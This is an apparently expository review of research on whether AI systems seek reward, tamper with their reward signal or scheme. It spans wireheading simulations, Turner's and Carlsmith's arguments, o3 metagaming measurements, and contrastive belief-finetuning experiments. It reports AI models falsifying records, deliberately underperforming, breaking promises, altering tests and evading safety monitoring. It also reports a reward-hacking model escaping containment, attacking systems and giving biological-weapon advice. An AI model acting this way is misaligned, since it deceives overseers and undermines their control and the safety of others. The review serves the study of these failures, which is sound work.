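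The theorem also covers only the long run, and it doesn't establish how small β has to be or how many episodes pass before the agent settles on benign models. With a very small β, the agent favours models with too little memory and needs more evidence to reject them. A model can also be benign even if, under that model, the agent raises its reward by interfering with something inside the room. The design is meant to remove ambitions outside the room, but it doesn't determine which link inside the room the agent takes to be its reward.

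### Experiments with reward the agent can disturb

The boxed agent is far too demanding to run, so researchers have tested simpler agents in small simulated worlds where the agent can reach the reward chain.

In *Categorizing Wireheading in Partially Embedded Agents* (2019), Majha, Sarkar and Zagami made AIXI gradually less separate from its environment. They call an agent partially embedded if its actions can affect its observations, rewards or beliefs, or the functions that produce them, as well as the state of the world. They used causal diagrams to identify six things such an agent might alter.

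| What the agent alters | When it has an incentive | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| The reward signal | Whenever it maximises that signal | Yes |
| The reward function | Whenever the function determines the signal | Yes |
| The observation signal | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
| The function that turns states into observations | If reward depends on observations | Yes |
| The stored belief about the world | If reward depends on beliefs | No |
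| The rule for updating beliefs | If reward depends on beliefs | No |

The last two rows pose a problem for proposals like Hibbard's. If a cleaning robot is rewarded for believing that a room is tidy, and it can edit the memory that stores its beliefs, it might write in that belief instead of tidying the room.

The experiments used AIXIjs, which runs approximations of AIXI in a web browser. The agent moved around square grids 7 to 20 cells wide, lost a little reward for each move and more for hitting a wall, and could earn a high reward at a dispenser whose position it did not know. Majha and colleagues also included a blue tile that altered one of the first four items in the table. In one version, stepping on the tile replaced every later reward with the largest whole number the software could handle reliably, about 10¹⁶. In another, it made every cell look as if it contained a dispenser.

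Agents that planned far enough ahead consistently went to the blue tile, while those with less computing power sometimes did not. Majha and colleagues illustrate this with individual runs but give no success rates. Any competent planner that can foresee the tile's effect should go there for a reward of 10¹⁶. The agent also knew the layout of the grid from the start, apart from the dispenser. The experiments therefore show that a planner will exploit a shortcut, but not that it can infer from its history which link of the chain its reward comes from.

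In 2020, Ramana Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind gave the chain a more physical form in REALab, a platform for simulated three-dimensional worlds. Feedback passes through registers made of blocks, and the learning program receives whatever value the blocks encode. An agent can push the blocks as it moves around, so it may corrupt its feedback by accident at first and then learn to do so because it increases the reward the program receives. In experiments, agents trained by standard reinforcement learning learned to tamper with the registers.

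In a companion paper, Jonathan Uesato and colleagues tested a remedy called decoupled approval. The agent asks for feedback on one action while carrying out another, chosen independently. If the action it carries out disturbs the blocks, the false feedback goes to the action it asked about, so training does not systematically favour tampering. Agents trained this way did their task without learning to tamper. These agents were neural networks in training, and their behaviour shows which actions the training reinforced, but not whether the networks had any hypothesis about the blocks.

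### Agents that predict their own actions

Wyeth and Hutter later revisited the assumption that AIXI stands outside its world. They examine versions of AIXI that treat the agent's actions as data to be explained by the same rules that generate its observations and rewards. The most obvious version puts a universal prior on the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. Such an agent could in principle consider that something in the environment affects its later actions, which the original AIXI rules out.

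The approach can fail because the agent has to be harder to compute than the worlds it considers. It predicts its actions with one distribution but chooses them by maximising reward, and it may choose an action that none of its hypotheses can describe. As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains, Wyeth and Hutter proposed Joint AIXI to illustrate such failures, not to solve them. Joint AIXI fails to learn some sequences chosen by an adversary.

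*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* adds a related objection. Joint AIXI's hypotheses are lower semicomputable, which means a program can approximate their probabilities ever more closely from below. Joint AIXI probably does not have this property, so its interaction with an environment may not be among its hypotheses. The usual argument that a Bayesian agent will learn to predict well requires the truth to be among the agent's hypotheses.

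Even a successful joint model would represent reward only as an entry in a sequence. The agent would still need a rule linking that entry to an image, a wire or a memory cell, and several such rules could fit everything it has seen.

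## Whether trained networks have beliefs about reward

AIXI and related agents maximise reward because their designers wrote reward into their formulas. Nobody writes a goal into a neural network, and training may produce a network that does not represent reward at all. Such a network would have no beliefs about which link in the chain is its reward, so Cohen's argument would not apply to it.

The best-known version of this objection is Turner's *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022). He calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers reward without completing its task to completing the task without reward. He expects that reinforcement learning will not generally produce such agents. His argument is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly without using a model of the world.

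### One policy-gradient update

The simplest of these methods, REINFORCE, changes the network's weights θ after an action by

$$\Delta\theta=\alpha\,r\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the network's input, *a* is the action it took, and π(*a*|*x*) is the probability the network gave that action. The gradient ∇ is the direction in which a small change to the weights would raise the log of that probability fastest. The designers choose the step size α, which is a small number.

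The reward *r* appears in the formula only as a multiplier. A reward of 0.8 moves the weights four times as far as a reward of 0.2, and a reward of 0 leaves them unchanged. More widely used methods, such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO), usually subtract an estimate of the expected reward first, so a reward below that estimate makes the action less probable. In either case, the formula does not depend on how the number reached the memory cell.

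To see what this means for the reward chain, suppose a network chooses between two actions, *a* and *a*′. For each action it predicts the number *d* that the box will show and the number *c* that the camera will see. It chooses *a* with probability

$$\pi(a)=\sigma\big(w_d\,[d(a)-d(a')]+w_c\,[c(a)-c(a')]\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

where *w*_d and *w*_c are the only weights that training changes. Planting trees leads to 0.8 on both the box and the camera, and idling leads to 0.3 on both. One network starts with all its weight on the box and another with all its weight on the camera, so both plant trees with probability σ(0.5), or about 0.62. If a network plants trees and the reward is 0.8, then with α set to 1 for simplicity, each of its two weights rises by 0.8 × 0.38 × 0.5, or about 0.15.

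| Network | Weights before (box, camera) | Weights after | Plants trees rather than idling | Covers the lens rather than planting trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with the box | 1, 0 | 1.15, 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.37 |
| Starts with the camera | 0, 1 | 0.15, 1.15 | 0.66 | 0.54 |

The two networks get the same update because the box and the camera agree about both actions. As long as they agree, training doesn't change the gap between a network's two weights. The starting weights therefore play much the same role as a Bayesian agent's prior.

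In the last column, each network has a new choice between planting trees and covering the lens with a paper that has a 1 on it. Covering the lens leaves the box at 0.3. Now the networks behave differently. If the first network covers the lens and the training program finds a 1 in the memory cell, the update lowers the network's weight on the box by 0.32 and raises its weight on the camera by 0.13. Training can shift this network's weight from the box towards the camera, but only after the network has covered the lens for some other reason.

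A real network might not contain either prediction. A habit of planting any seedling in view would earn the same reward, and the update would strengthen that habit instead.

### What the updates strengthen

In Turner's example, a trainer presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The robot's network is processing images of rubbish and bins at those moments, so the updates strengthen whatever leads the robot to pick up rubbish when it sees some. If the robot later learns that the button causes the updates, it could press the button itself. But this would only make it more likely to press the button in future, and its training has given it no reason to want that.

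If a network already chose actions because it expected reward from them, the updates would strengthen that motive, and the network could come to seek reward. Turner sees no reason to assume that a network starts out this way. If the robot always tidies a blue room, it would be just as justified to assume that it tidies to make the walls blue.

Turner argues that the robot need not eventually find the button, even though some reinforcement learning algorithms are proven to converge to an optimal policy, because the proofs assume far more exploration than any real agent could survive. If they applied to people, anyone would end up crossing the world for a sufficiently rewarding drug. He advises trainers to keep the button out of reach until the robot can foresee what pressing it would do. By then, a robot that cares about tidiness should leave the button alone, because pressing it would make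 the robot tidy less. Turner also quotes Quintin Pope, who notes that the robot might still want control of the button for a different reason, to stop other people from changing its values.

Turner expects some networks to have weaker, secondary values concerning reward. He also allows that training on many kinds of task might reinforce thoughts about reward in all of them, while thoughts about mazes or sonnets would help in only a few. He had not analysed networks that begin as language models. This is a serious gap, because a language model has already been trained on text about reward and grading before its reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may be able to strengthen thoughts about reward from the start.

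Turner accepts that AIXI would seize its reward but doesn't think trained networks become more like AIXI as they improve. Others dispute how widely his claim holds. The forum question *When is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern thinks reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and it asks for proofs or experiments that would establish which ones.

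### The comparison with evolution

One argument for reward-seeking is that training selects for high reward and so should produce networks that aim at it. Turner answers that evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness, roughly success at passing on one's genes, yet most people don't aim at that. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally strongly for whatever always accompanies it. If a robot gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training selects just as much for reaching red objects.

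In the Hear This Idea interview, Cohen replies that evolution is slow and people are still evolving. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for human desires to have adapted to them. He would expect more people to deliberately maximise their fitness after many more generations. He grants that weak selection with long gaps between updates may never produce a reward maximiser, but he expects future algorithms to discard less successful policies much faster than evolution does.

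Cohen also argues that evolution learns only from what happens to real organisms, whereas a training program with a model of the world can simulate situations that have never occurred. It could simulate a world with sperm banks, identify which policies would do badly there and correct them in advance.

Evolution is a valid counterexample to the claim that selecting for something always produces agents that aim at it, which is all Turner needs, but it is weak evidence about how often training produces reward-seekers. Cohen's point about imagined situations could matter more, because a training program that uses them might reinforce covering the lens before any agent had touched the camera. But it would do so only if its model predicted that reward follows the camera and not the box. A model that learned from data in which the two always agreed has no evidence for that prediction, so the original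 ambiguity also applies to the training program's model.

### Working out a new goal on the spot

Cohen's main reply to Turner returns to the agent that plays one unfamiliar video game after another. The agent has to find out what counts as success in each game, so it must treat some observation, such as the score on the screen, as evidence about its goal. Cohen regards treating the score this way as equivalent to believing that the score is its reward, whether or not anybody calls it a belief. The score reaches the agent through physical equipment, so the agent can interfere with it.

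This shows that a versatile policy has to learn its goals from something it observes, but not that it has to want that observation for its own sake. Like some of the value learners described earlier, a network could treat the score only as evidence of what the game's designers want players to do, so it would gain nothing by faking a high score. If no game in training lets the player alter the score, this network earns the same rewards as one that wants a high score for its own sake, and the updates favour neither. If some games do allow it and the altered score counts as reward, the updates favour the network that alters the score.

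Cohen also thinks it would take tremendous evidence to show that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to get reward. But a network might do so by trying very hard at its tasks, as long as those tasks earn reward. Cohen accepts this for narrowly trained systems like the chess agent.

Cohen's earlier example of the star that moved shows why certainty about a goal would limit more general agents. In many experiments of this kind, the agent could not correct itself even if it were open-minded, because it receives no reward after training. Cohen takes this as a sign that agents without access to reward will be of limited use in some settings.

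### The agent that ran past the coin

The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a simple video game that Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018) introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*. A character starts at the far left of a level and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right, which brings the only reward.

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a network on 100,000 of these levels for 200 million time steps, with a reward of 10 for the coin. When they then put the coin in random places, the network still avoided obstacles skilfully but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new situation but pursues the wrong goal.

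At least three goals fit the training levels: getting the coin, reaching the wall behind it and moving right. Langosco and colleagues could compare these because their system had an actor, which chose moves, and a critic, which helped train the actor by estimating how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were much higher near the end of a level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the critic's estimate typically peaked just before the wall, but the actor continued through the wall each of the 114 times it got there.

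The critic is the part of this system most like a belief about reward, because its only function is to predict reward. Its prediction was wrong in the new levels, and the actor didn't act on it. So finding an accurate prediction of reward inside a network would not show that the network acts on that prediction.

Other games gave similar results. A network trained to reach a yellow line in a maze later chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Another was rewarded for opening chests with keys, in mazes where keys were scarce. When keys were plentiful, it collected all of them before opening the last chests, although it needed only half. Occasionally it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only showed the keys it was already carrying.

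More varied training helps. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when just 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that a network trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level later collected coins placed anywhere in the level.

In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tried to correct the agent's goal without giving any reward in the new levels. Their program explored 50 of these levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for reaching the coin and one for reaching the right-hand end. A person then chose between two images, each typical of one candidate.

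| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Always moves right, with random jumps | 55.50% |
| Standard trained network | 59.13% |
| Network that maximises the average of both candidates | 65.42% |
| Network that maximises the candidate a person chose | 71.70% |

The standard network did barely better than an agent that only moves right, and Armstrong and colleagues suggest that it did so by avoiding obstacles. The improvement from one human choice is encouraging, but the algorithm is proprietary and most of the evidence comes from a single game.

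The experiments show that training doesn't always determine which goal a network learns, and that the network's built-in tendencies then help determine it. No agent in these games could reach the equipment that delivered its reward, so the experiments don't show whether a network's learned goal would ever be about a camera or a memory cell.

### Networks that value part of the reward process

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers what networks would do if they did settle on such a link. He divides the reward process into four parts. Equipment collects data about the network's behaviour, a person or program evaluates the data, a computer stores the resulting reward, and a training program uses it to update the weights. During training, a network that does well at one of these parts nearly always does well at the others.

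Carlsmith uses the term "training-gamer" for a network that understands this process and deliberately tries to do well according to some part of it. He compares it to an engineer who works to get good performance reviews rather than to make good widgets. Some training-gamers value part of the process for its own sake, and they might behave very differently depending on which part.

| Part the network values | What it might do if it could |
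|---|---|
| Data from the sensors | Interfere with the sensors' readings |
| The evaluation | Manipulate the person or program that gives the rating |
| The stored reward | Change the number in the database |
| The weight update | Get the training program to reinforce its present behaviour |

Carlsmith also distinguishes between a network that values the reward it will actually receive and one that values the reward it would receive if somebody selected its work for evaluation. Only the first has a reason to try to get its work selected. A network might also value whatever its evaluators would have thought under the rules of 2023, even after the rules have changed. Nobody is running the old process any more, so it is less clear what the network would gain by interfering with anything. This goal resembles the counterfactual goals described earlier.

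Carlsmith agrees with Turner that reinforcement learning does not have to produce a network that values reward. But he thinks this outcome deserves special attention, because trainers can detect and penalise many of the alternatives. If a network values curiosity, for example, they can put it in situations where curiosity earns no reward.

The goal the trainers intended is harder to separate from reward. If they want a network to collect gold coins but its goal is gold objects in general, they can offer it gold cupcakes and penalise it for taking them. This does not work on a network whose goal is reward itself, because it will take the coins as long as the trainers reward that. So thorough training rules out neither the intended goal nor reward-seeking, unless the network gets a chance to tamper with its reward.

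A preference for simple goals may not decide between them either. Carlsmith imagines a network with 2⁵⁰ concepts, any of which could become its goal. Specifying one of them takes at most 50 bits. At one weight per bit, that is 50 weights in a network that might have a trillion. He offers this only as a rough intuition.

### Which motivations training reinforces

The behavioural selection model, which Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed in 2025, predicts a network's motivations by identifying which ones would lead to behaviour that training reinforces. It covers the whole of training, including tasks where the links of the reward chain conflict, whereas Turner asks what a network is thinking when reward arrives.

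Those tasks can matter even when they are rare. Suppose a network that writes software has two competing motivations, one to write programs that work and one to make the results file report success. The odds start at 999 to 1 in favour of working programs, and each task multiplies each motivation's share by the reward it would earn. On most tasks the file is protected, so both motivations lead to the same program and the odds stay the same. On one task in 100, the network can edit the file. Honest work then earns 0.8 and editing earns 1, which shifts the odds towards editing by a factor of 1.25. After 31 such tasks, or about 3,100 tasks in all, the motivation to edit the file has the larger share.

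If the designers catch half the edits and give them no reward, editing earns only 0.5 on average, and the odds shift toward the other motivation. Supervision during training can therefore determine which motivation the network learns, even if it covers only the rare tasks where the two lead to different behaviour.

A network might also seek reward only to gain power later, and Carlsmith calls such a network a schemer. In training, it edits the file whenever a network that values a good report would, so it earns the same rewards and the relative odds of the two networks never change. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up post, stresses that nearly identical behaviour in training can have radically different results in deployment, depending on its motive.

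The follow-up post defends the model as a useful guide for the short to medium term but concedes that the model leaves out reflection. A network that thinks about its own motives might change them in ways its past rewards do not explain.

### Predictions for a covered lens

Suppose the box, the camera and the memory cell always agreed during training, and a capable network can now cover the lens for the first time.

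| View | Prediction |
|---|---|
| Turner | It keeps doing what earned reward before, even if it understands what covering the lens would do |
| Cohen | If it has to work out new goals as it acts, it tests the lens when the test is cheap, and keeps control of the image if reward follows |
| Carlsmith | It covers the lens if it values the sensor data, but may go straight to the database if it values the stored reward |
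| Behavioural selection | Its training behaviour cannot settle the matter, so the result depends on which motivation it was inclined towards from the start |

The four views differ less if the network keeps receiving updates. Under all four, once the network has covered the lens and the training program has recorded a high reward, it will probably cover the lens again. They differ most about a network that has never tampered, and about one that no longer receives any reward.

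Carlsmith describes a direct test in which a network that understands its situation is given control over every part of the reward process and observed. If the network values reward for its own sake, it has no reason to hold back, because tampering would increase its reward. A schemer might suspect a trap and leave everything alone, so good behaviour would not distinguish a schemer from a network that only wants to do its task.

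## Experiments on what language models think is rewarded

Many recent language models write out their reasoning before they answer, so researchers can look for beliefs about reward in what a model writes. They can also examine the activity inside its network, or change its beliefs and see how it behaves.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research (2026) define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and lets its behaviour depend on what it believes the grader rewards. The definition covers graders that score a model in training or in a test, and monitors that watch it in use. It applies whether the model wants approval for its own sake or as a means to something else. A model may also seek reward on programming tasks but not in ordinary conversation.

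A model hacks its reward when it exploits a flaw in how its work is rewarded, for example by disabling a test that its program would fail. Reward hacking and thinking about a grader can each occur without the other.

| | Exploits a flaw | Does the task properly |
|---|---|---|
| **Acts on beliefs about the grader** | Disables a test because it expects the test to decide its reward | Writes a good program because it expects the grader to check |
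| **Does not** | Disables difficult tests out of habit | Writes a good program because the user needs one |

The boat-racing program that circled in a lagoon to collect points hacked its reward, but Højmark and colleagues do not count it as a reward-seeker because it had no concept of a grader. They accept Turner's point that a network can earn high reward without representing reward. The two models in the right-hand column are hard to tell apart because they write the same program.

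### What models write about their graders

One way to separate them is to read their reasoning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) say a model is metagaming when it reasons about feedback or oversight outside the scenario of its task. The term comes from tabletop games, where players metagame by using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. In *Metagaming Matters for Training, Evaluation, and Oversight*, they tracked this reasoning through a part of the training of OpenAI's o3 that came before safety training, when reinforcement learning was meant only to make the model more capable.

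On alignment tests, the share of answers in which o3 wrote that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although its training included no alignment tasks. It never wrote this on hard engineering tests, but the broader kind of metagaming increased on both kinds of test. In a test about falsifying records, metagaming rose steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed, so the increase there was not simply due to the model writing more.

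Metagaming also depended on what the model stood to gain. In one test, o3 learned that scoring above a threshold would stop its developers from deploying it, and as training progressed, it reasoned more about being evaluated. When the researchers reversed the rule, so that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment, they saw no such increase.

The next table compares the percentage of answers with metagaming from a late checkpoint (a copy of the model saved near the end of this training) and from the o3 that OpenAI released after safety training.

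| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| An impossible programming task that the model could falsely claim to have finished | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Records that the model could falsify to avoid a penalty | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Questions that the model could answer wrongly on purpose so as to remain deployable | 23.5% | 54.5% |

Falsification fell from 95.2% to 0.7% in the second test, but deliberately wrong answers rose from 1.7% to 10.8% in the third. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the apparent success of safety training in the second test meant that o3 had become honest for good reasons or that it had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

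Stated reasoning has other weaknesses as evidence. In one test, o3 could give a safety board a false copy of its survey answers. It reasoned about oversight more and more as training went on, but its rate of misconduct ended close to where it began. It also increasingly used words such as "watchers" and "scoreboard" to refer to oversight, which the researchers discovered only by reading many transcripts. A participant in the forum discussion of *Metagaming matters for training evaluation and oversight* describes "mental gymnastics" in which the model interprets its instructions so that the misconduct is what its developers wanted. If the model arrives at that interpretation after deciding what to do, the interpretation is weak evidence of why it acted.

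*Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical forum post, re-examines the published transcripts and questions whether they show what is claimed. The discussion there also quotes two caveats from Schoen and Nitishinskaya, that metagaming is not harmful in itself and that o3 rarely succeeded in hacking its reward over the period they studied. The second caveat helps distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking, since o3 came to think much more about reward without often hacking it.

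Safety training may suppress reasoning about reward only temporarily. In *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward*, the released o3 scored lower than two other checkpoints, and a reader suggests that safety training took place between those checkpoints and the release. The reader also quotes researchers who saw this reasoning increase again when models got more capabilities training after safety training, though the researchers had not looked into it closely.

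### What models do not write down

A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite two system cards, the reports Anthropic publishes with its Claude models. For Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model wrote nothing about it. For Claude Fable 5, simple programs that read the network's activity could detect when the model was in an easily exploited environment. When researchers suppressed the activity associated with the grader, the model's behaviour changed and its training reward fell.

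The Fable 5 result is the stronger of the two because suppressing the signal showed that it played a part in the model's decisions. A signal can be present without affecting decisions, like the reward prediction that the CoinRun network did not act on. But Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account of their study, that these results concern awareness of a grader and do not measure reward-seeking directly. A model could represent its grader to understand the task.

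AI agents have also shown interest in the grader outside the laboratory. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August that the agents seemed to have done this mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked.

### Two copies with opposite beliefs

Højmark and colleagues wanted to measure how a model would act if it believed something different about its grader. The easy way to change that belief is to add a statement to the prompt. In one such test, a user asked for an odd number, but a stray block of data showed a grader that rewarded even numbers, and a late o3 checkpoint answered 4.

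Prompts become unreliable once a model suspects it is being tested. One model reasoned that it should side with the users because graders would reward that. Another decided that the grader's stated preference was a trap and followed OpenAI's leadership instead. The first model was seeking reward, but someone reading only its answer would have concluded that it cared about users.

The researchers therefore changed models' beliefs through synthetic document finetuning, which further trains a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and transcripts from a world in which some claim is true. The documents described what various parties prefer but never how AI models respond to those preferences, because a model that read about such responses might simply have imitated them.

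Teaching a model a single new belief was not enough to show whom it was trying to please. If a model learns that the grader rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of building a list in Python code, and then uses more of them, it may want to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like comprehensions too. Early experiments had this problem. The researchers had trained a model to please OpenAI's leadership and then taught it that a European law required comprehensions. The model concluded that the leadership must want the company to obey the law, and wrote comprehensions.

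In the final design, each new belief about the grader comes with an opposing belief about somebody else. One copy of the model learns that the grader *G* prefers a feature *f*, while another authority *D* prefers its opposite, ¬*f*. A second copy learns the reverse. If *R* is the share of answers that have the feature, the grader gap is

$$R(G_f,D_{\neg f})-R(G_{\neg f},D_f)$$

If the first copy uses comprehensions in 70% of its answers and the second in 40%, the gap is 30 percentage points in the grader's favour. The gap would be negative if the copies followed the other authority instead, and about zero if they followed neither.

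Percentage points can mislead when a feature is already very common or very rare, because the rate has little room to move. The researchers therefore also report the gap in log-odds. If *R*₁ is the first copy's rate and *R*₂ the second copy's, this gap is

$$\ln\frac{R_1}{1-R_1}-\ln\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

The difference in log-odds is about 1.25 for rates of 70% and 40%, and about 1.69 for rates of 98% and 90%, although the second pair is only 8 percentage points apart. A rate of exactly 0% or 100% would make the log-odds infinite, so the researchers add one imaginary answer of each kind before calculating the rates.

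The experiments used three choices in Python code that have no right answer: comprehensions or explicit loops, single or double quotation marks, and handling errors gracefully or stopping at once. The authorities were an automatic OpenAI grader, the users of AI coding assistants, OpenAI's leadership and a set of fictional EU laws. The invented laws should have little bearing on how a model writes code, so they served as a control. Each copy of the model trained on about 9,200 documents, half about one of its two authorities and half about the other.

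### The trend during o3's training

Højmark and colleagues applied this method to four checkpoints from the capabilities training that Schoen and Nitishinskaya had studied. They finetuned 36 copies of each checkpoint, one for each combination of three features, six pairs of authorities and two directions. They then tested each copy on 14 kinds of programming task, collecting about 300 answers for each kind.

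Averaged over all the tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew between the earliest and the latest checkpoint, whether the grader was paired with the users, the leadership or EU law. The estimated probability of an increase was 1.000, to three decimal places, for each of these pairs. The gaps between the other authorities changed much less. The probability that the gap between users and EU law increased was also high, at 0.980, so the size of a change matters as well as its probability.

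The trend varied by task. On short Python exercises, the gap grew for every pair that included the grader. On tasks that combined code with an ethical dilemma, the gap between grader and users probably shrank (the probability of an increase was 0.171), and the researchers do not know why.

The grader's gap might have grown only because later checkpoints remember the documents better while working on the tasks. They did mention the new beliefs more often in their reasoning, which gives this explanation some support. Højmark and colleagues repeated the analysis using only answers whose reasoning recalled the authorities' preferences correctly, and the probability that the gap had grown was still at least 0.997 for each opponent. But on ten of the tasks, this filter kept at most 1.1% of the earliest checkpoint's answers. Those few answers may not be typical, so the check is weaker evidence than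 the high probability suggests.

Another possibility is that a model that is better at programming associates code more closely with graders than with executives. The researchers propose testing this with cases where the grader's preferences conflict with Python's official style guide, but they have not done so. All the checkpoints also come from one training run of one model.

### Promises and false reports

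Quotation marks have no moral importance, so the researchers also tested honesty. They taught one copy that the grader rewards finishing the task at all costs and that OpenAI's leadership demands honesty. The other copy learned the reverse. Each copy then got a programming task and had to promise its supervisor not to use a particular tool, but it could not finish the task without that tool. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise in about 300 answers.

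| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished | Gap | Factor by which the odds differ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points | 2 |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points | 68 |

The logarithm of the last column is the gap in log-odds, which is about 0.75 for the early checkpoint and 4.2 for the late one. A second test, in which the model could file false reports to avoid bad consequences, showed the same pattern.

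The late checkpoint already broke its promise about 87% of the time before this finetuning, so teaching it that the grader wanted the task finished did not make it dishonest. Only the opposite lesson changed its behaviour, making it keep its promise most of the time. On the early checkpoint, both lessons reduced promise-breaking well below its original rate, perhaps because all the documents drew attention to honesty.

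In a transcript that Højmark and colleagues chose as an illustration, the late checkpoint recalls that the leadership treats any broken commitment as a serious failure. It then reasons that a grader would run tests on its program, calls its own plan "explicit deception", and carries it out. Here the stated reasoning matches the measured behaviour, which makes each more convincing.

A more charitable reading is that the model obeys the grader because OpenAI built the grader. Like one of the value learners described earlier, the model might treat the grader as better evidence of what the company wants than an executive's speech. Models that the researchers had trained to please the grader sometimes reasoned this way, ranking it highly because it belonged to OpenAI. The documents about honesty make this reading strained, since they state plainly what the leadership wants. The reading is harder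 to rule out when the grader conflicts with users, because a model might sincerely rank users below the company.

### Models with known tendencies

There is no independent measure of how much o3 seeks reward, so the researchers also tested their method on models whose tendencies they knew. They trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download: one to please the grader, one to please the users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python exercises, each version showed a large gap in favour of the authority it was trained to please. For example, the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader over the users by 81 points on comprehensions.

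On the other three kinds of task, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader, but less than the original model had. The method therefore detected the direction of the change even where it got the final ranking wrong, which is a reason to trust comparisons between two versions of a model more than a single score.

For a more independent check, Højmark and colleagues used two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained without their involvement. Both models had learned to pass programming tasks by altering the tests. The table shows the average gap on comprehensions between the grader and its three opponents, based on about 1,000 answers per finetuned copy.

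| Model | Before reward-hacking training | After |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI | 2 points | 15 points |

The documents did not mention the tricks that the models had learned, so a habit of altering tests would not explain why they followed the grader's coding preferences. The training seems to have made them more generally inclined to do what the grader rewards. Redwood also had the impression that gpt-oss-120b took up reward hacking more strongly, which fits its larger increase. Kimi's scores are harder to interpret, since there is no obvious reason why OpenAI's leadership would influence a model from another company.

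The method may not work on future models. A model that notices the implanted beliefs could hide its real preferences, and a gap of zero might only mean that the model didn't believe the documents. In the forum discussion of *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, a reader asks whether the method works partly because no developer has yet made such measurements part of training, so models have had no reason to distrust their training documents.

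### A model trained on tasks it could exploit

In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic studied how reward hacking during training affects a model's behaviour. It used large-scale reinforcement learning to train a model the size of Claude Opus, one of its largest, on 80 of its real training environments that it knew were vulnerable to reward hacking. Anthropic named the model Hacker-Opus and considers it a plausible example of what an ordinary training run might produce if developers made little effort to prevent hacking.

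The model learned to hack its reward in training, then did much worse things in simulated tests. It broke out of its containment environment and attacked other systems to get an answer key, in one case after describing the target as real. It tried to evade safety monitoring so that it could cheat. It gave advice about biological weapons when that would satisfy a grader, and was willing to tamper with its own reward function. In its reasoning, it expressed a strong desire to satisfy the grader or get a high score.

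Hacker-Opus seemed well behaved when there was no clear grader or when no misconduct would earn a high reward. Anthropic found no evidence that it tried to preserve itself, sabotage research or collect reward beyond the current episode (the task it was working on). This fits the classic reward-seeker described in Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, a model that wants a high reward on the current episode. *Fitness-Seekers* warns that some similar motives are about as plausible and carry different risks.

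The comparison between tests with and without a grader is less controlled than the one in Højmark and colleagues' contrastive study, which kept the task the same and changed only what the model had learned about the authorities. When a test has no grader and offers nothing to gain by cheating, a model's good behaviour may mean that it pursues only reward, or just that it had no reason to cheat.

Anthropic also ran the simulated attacks with the checkpoint it had started from, and that model never attacked anything without permission, so the additional training caused the change in behavior. This comparison alone does not show how much the flaws in the environments contributed and how much reinforcement learning in general did, although the model's stated interest in graders points to the flaws. Anthropic concludes only tentatively that reward hacking in training may have contributed to recent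 security incidents involving AI agents.

Hacker-Opus was also very hard to recognise as misaligned in ordinary behavioural tests, as one would expect of a model that behaves well when it thinks good behaviour earns reward. Similarly, in an assessment of real incidents involving its models, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release checks had given no warning of misalignment this severe.

### The grader's judgement and the stored number

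None of the contrastive tests shows which link of the reward chain a model optimizes for. They set the grader's preferences against those of a user or developer, so they test whether the model pursues the goal its designers intended. A model that optimizes for the grader's approval and one that optimizes for the number the training program stores would both write single quotation marks if the grader preferred them, because in the documents a good verdict always leads to a good score. In Cohen's terms, these tests can provide evidence against the most distal model of reward, but they cannot distinguish among the more proximal ones.

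Willingness to alter a reward function comes closer, because altering it separates the reward number from the judgement that used to determine it. Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024) had already investigated such tampering in language models. The table shows what three kinds of behaviour suggest about a model's motive.

| Behaviour | Motive it counts against | Motives that still fit |
|---|---|---|
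| Follows the grader's taste in code against the user's | Pleasing the user | A good verdict, or a high stored number |
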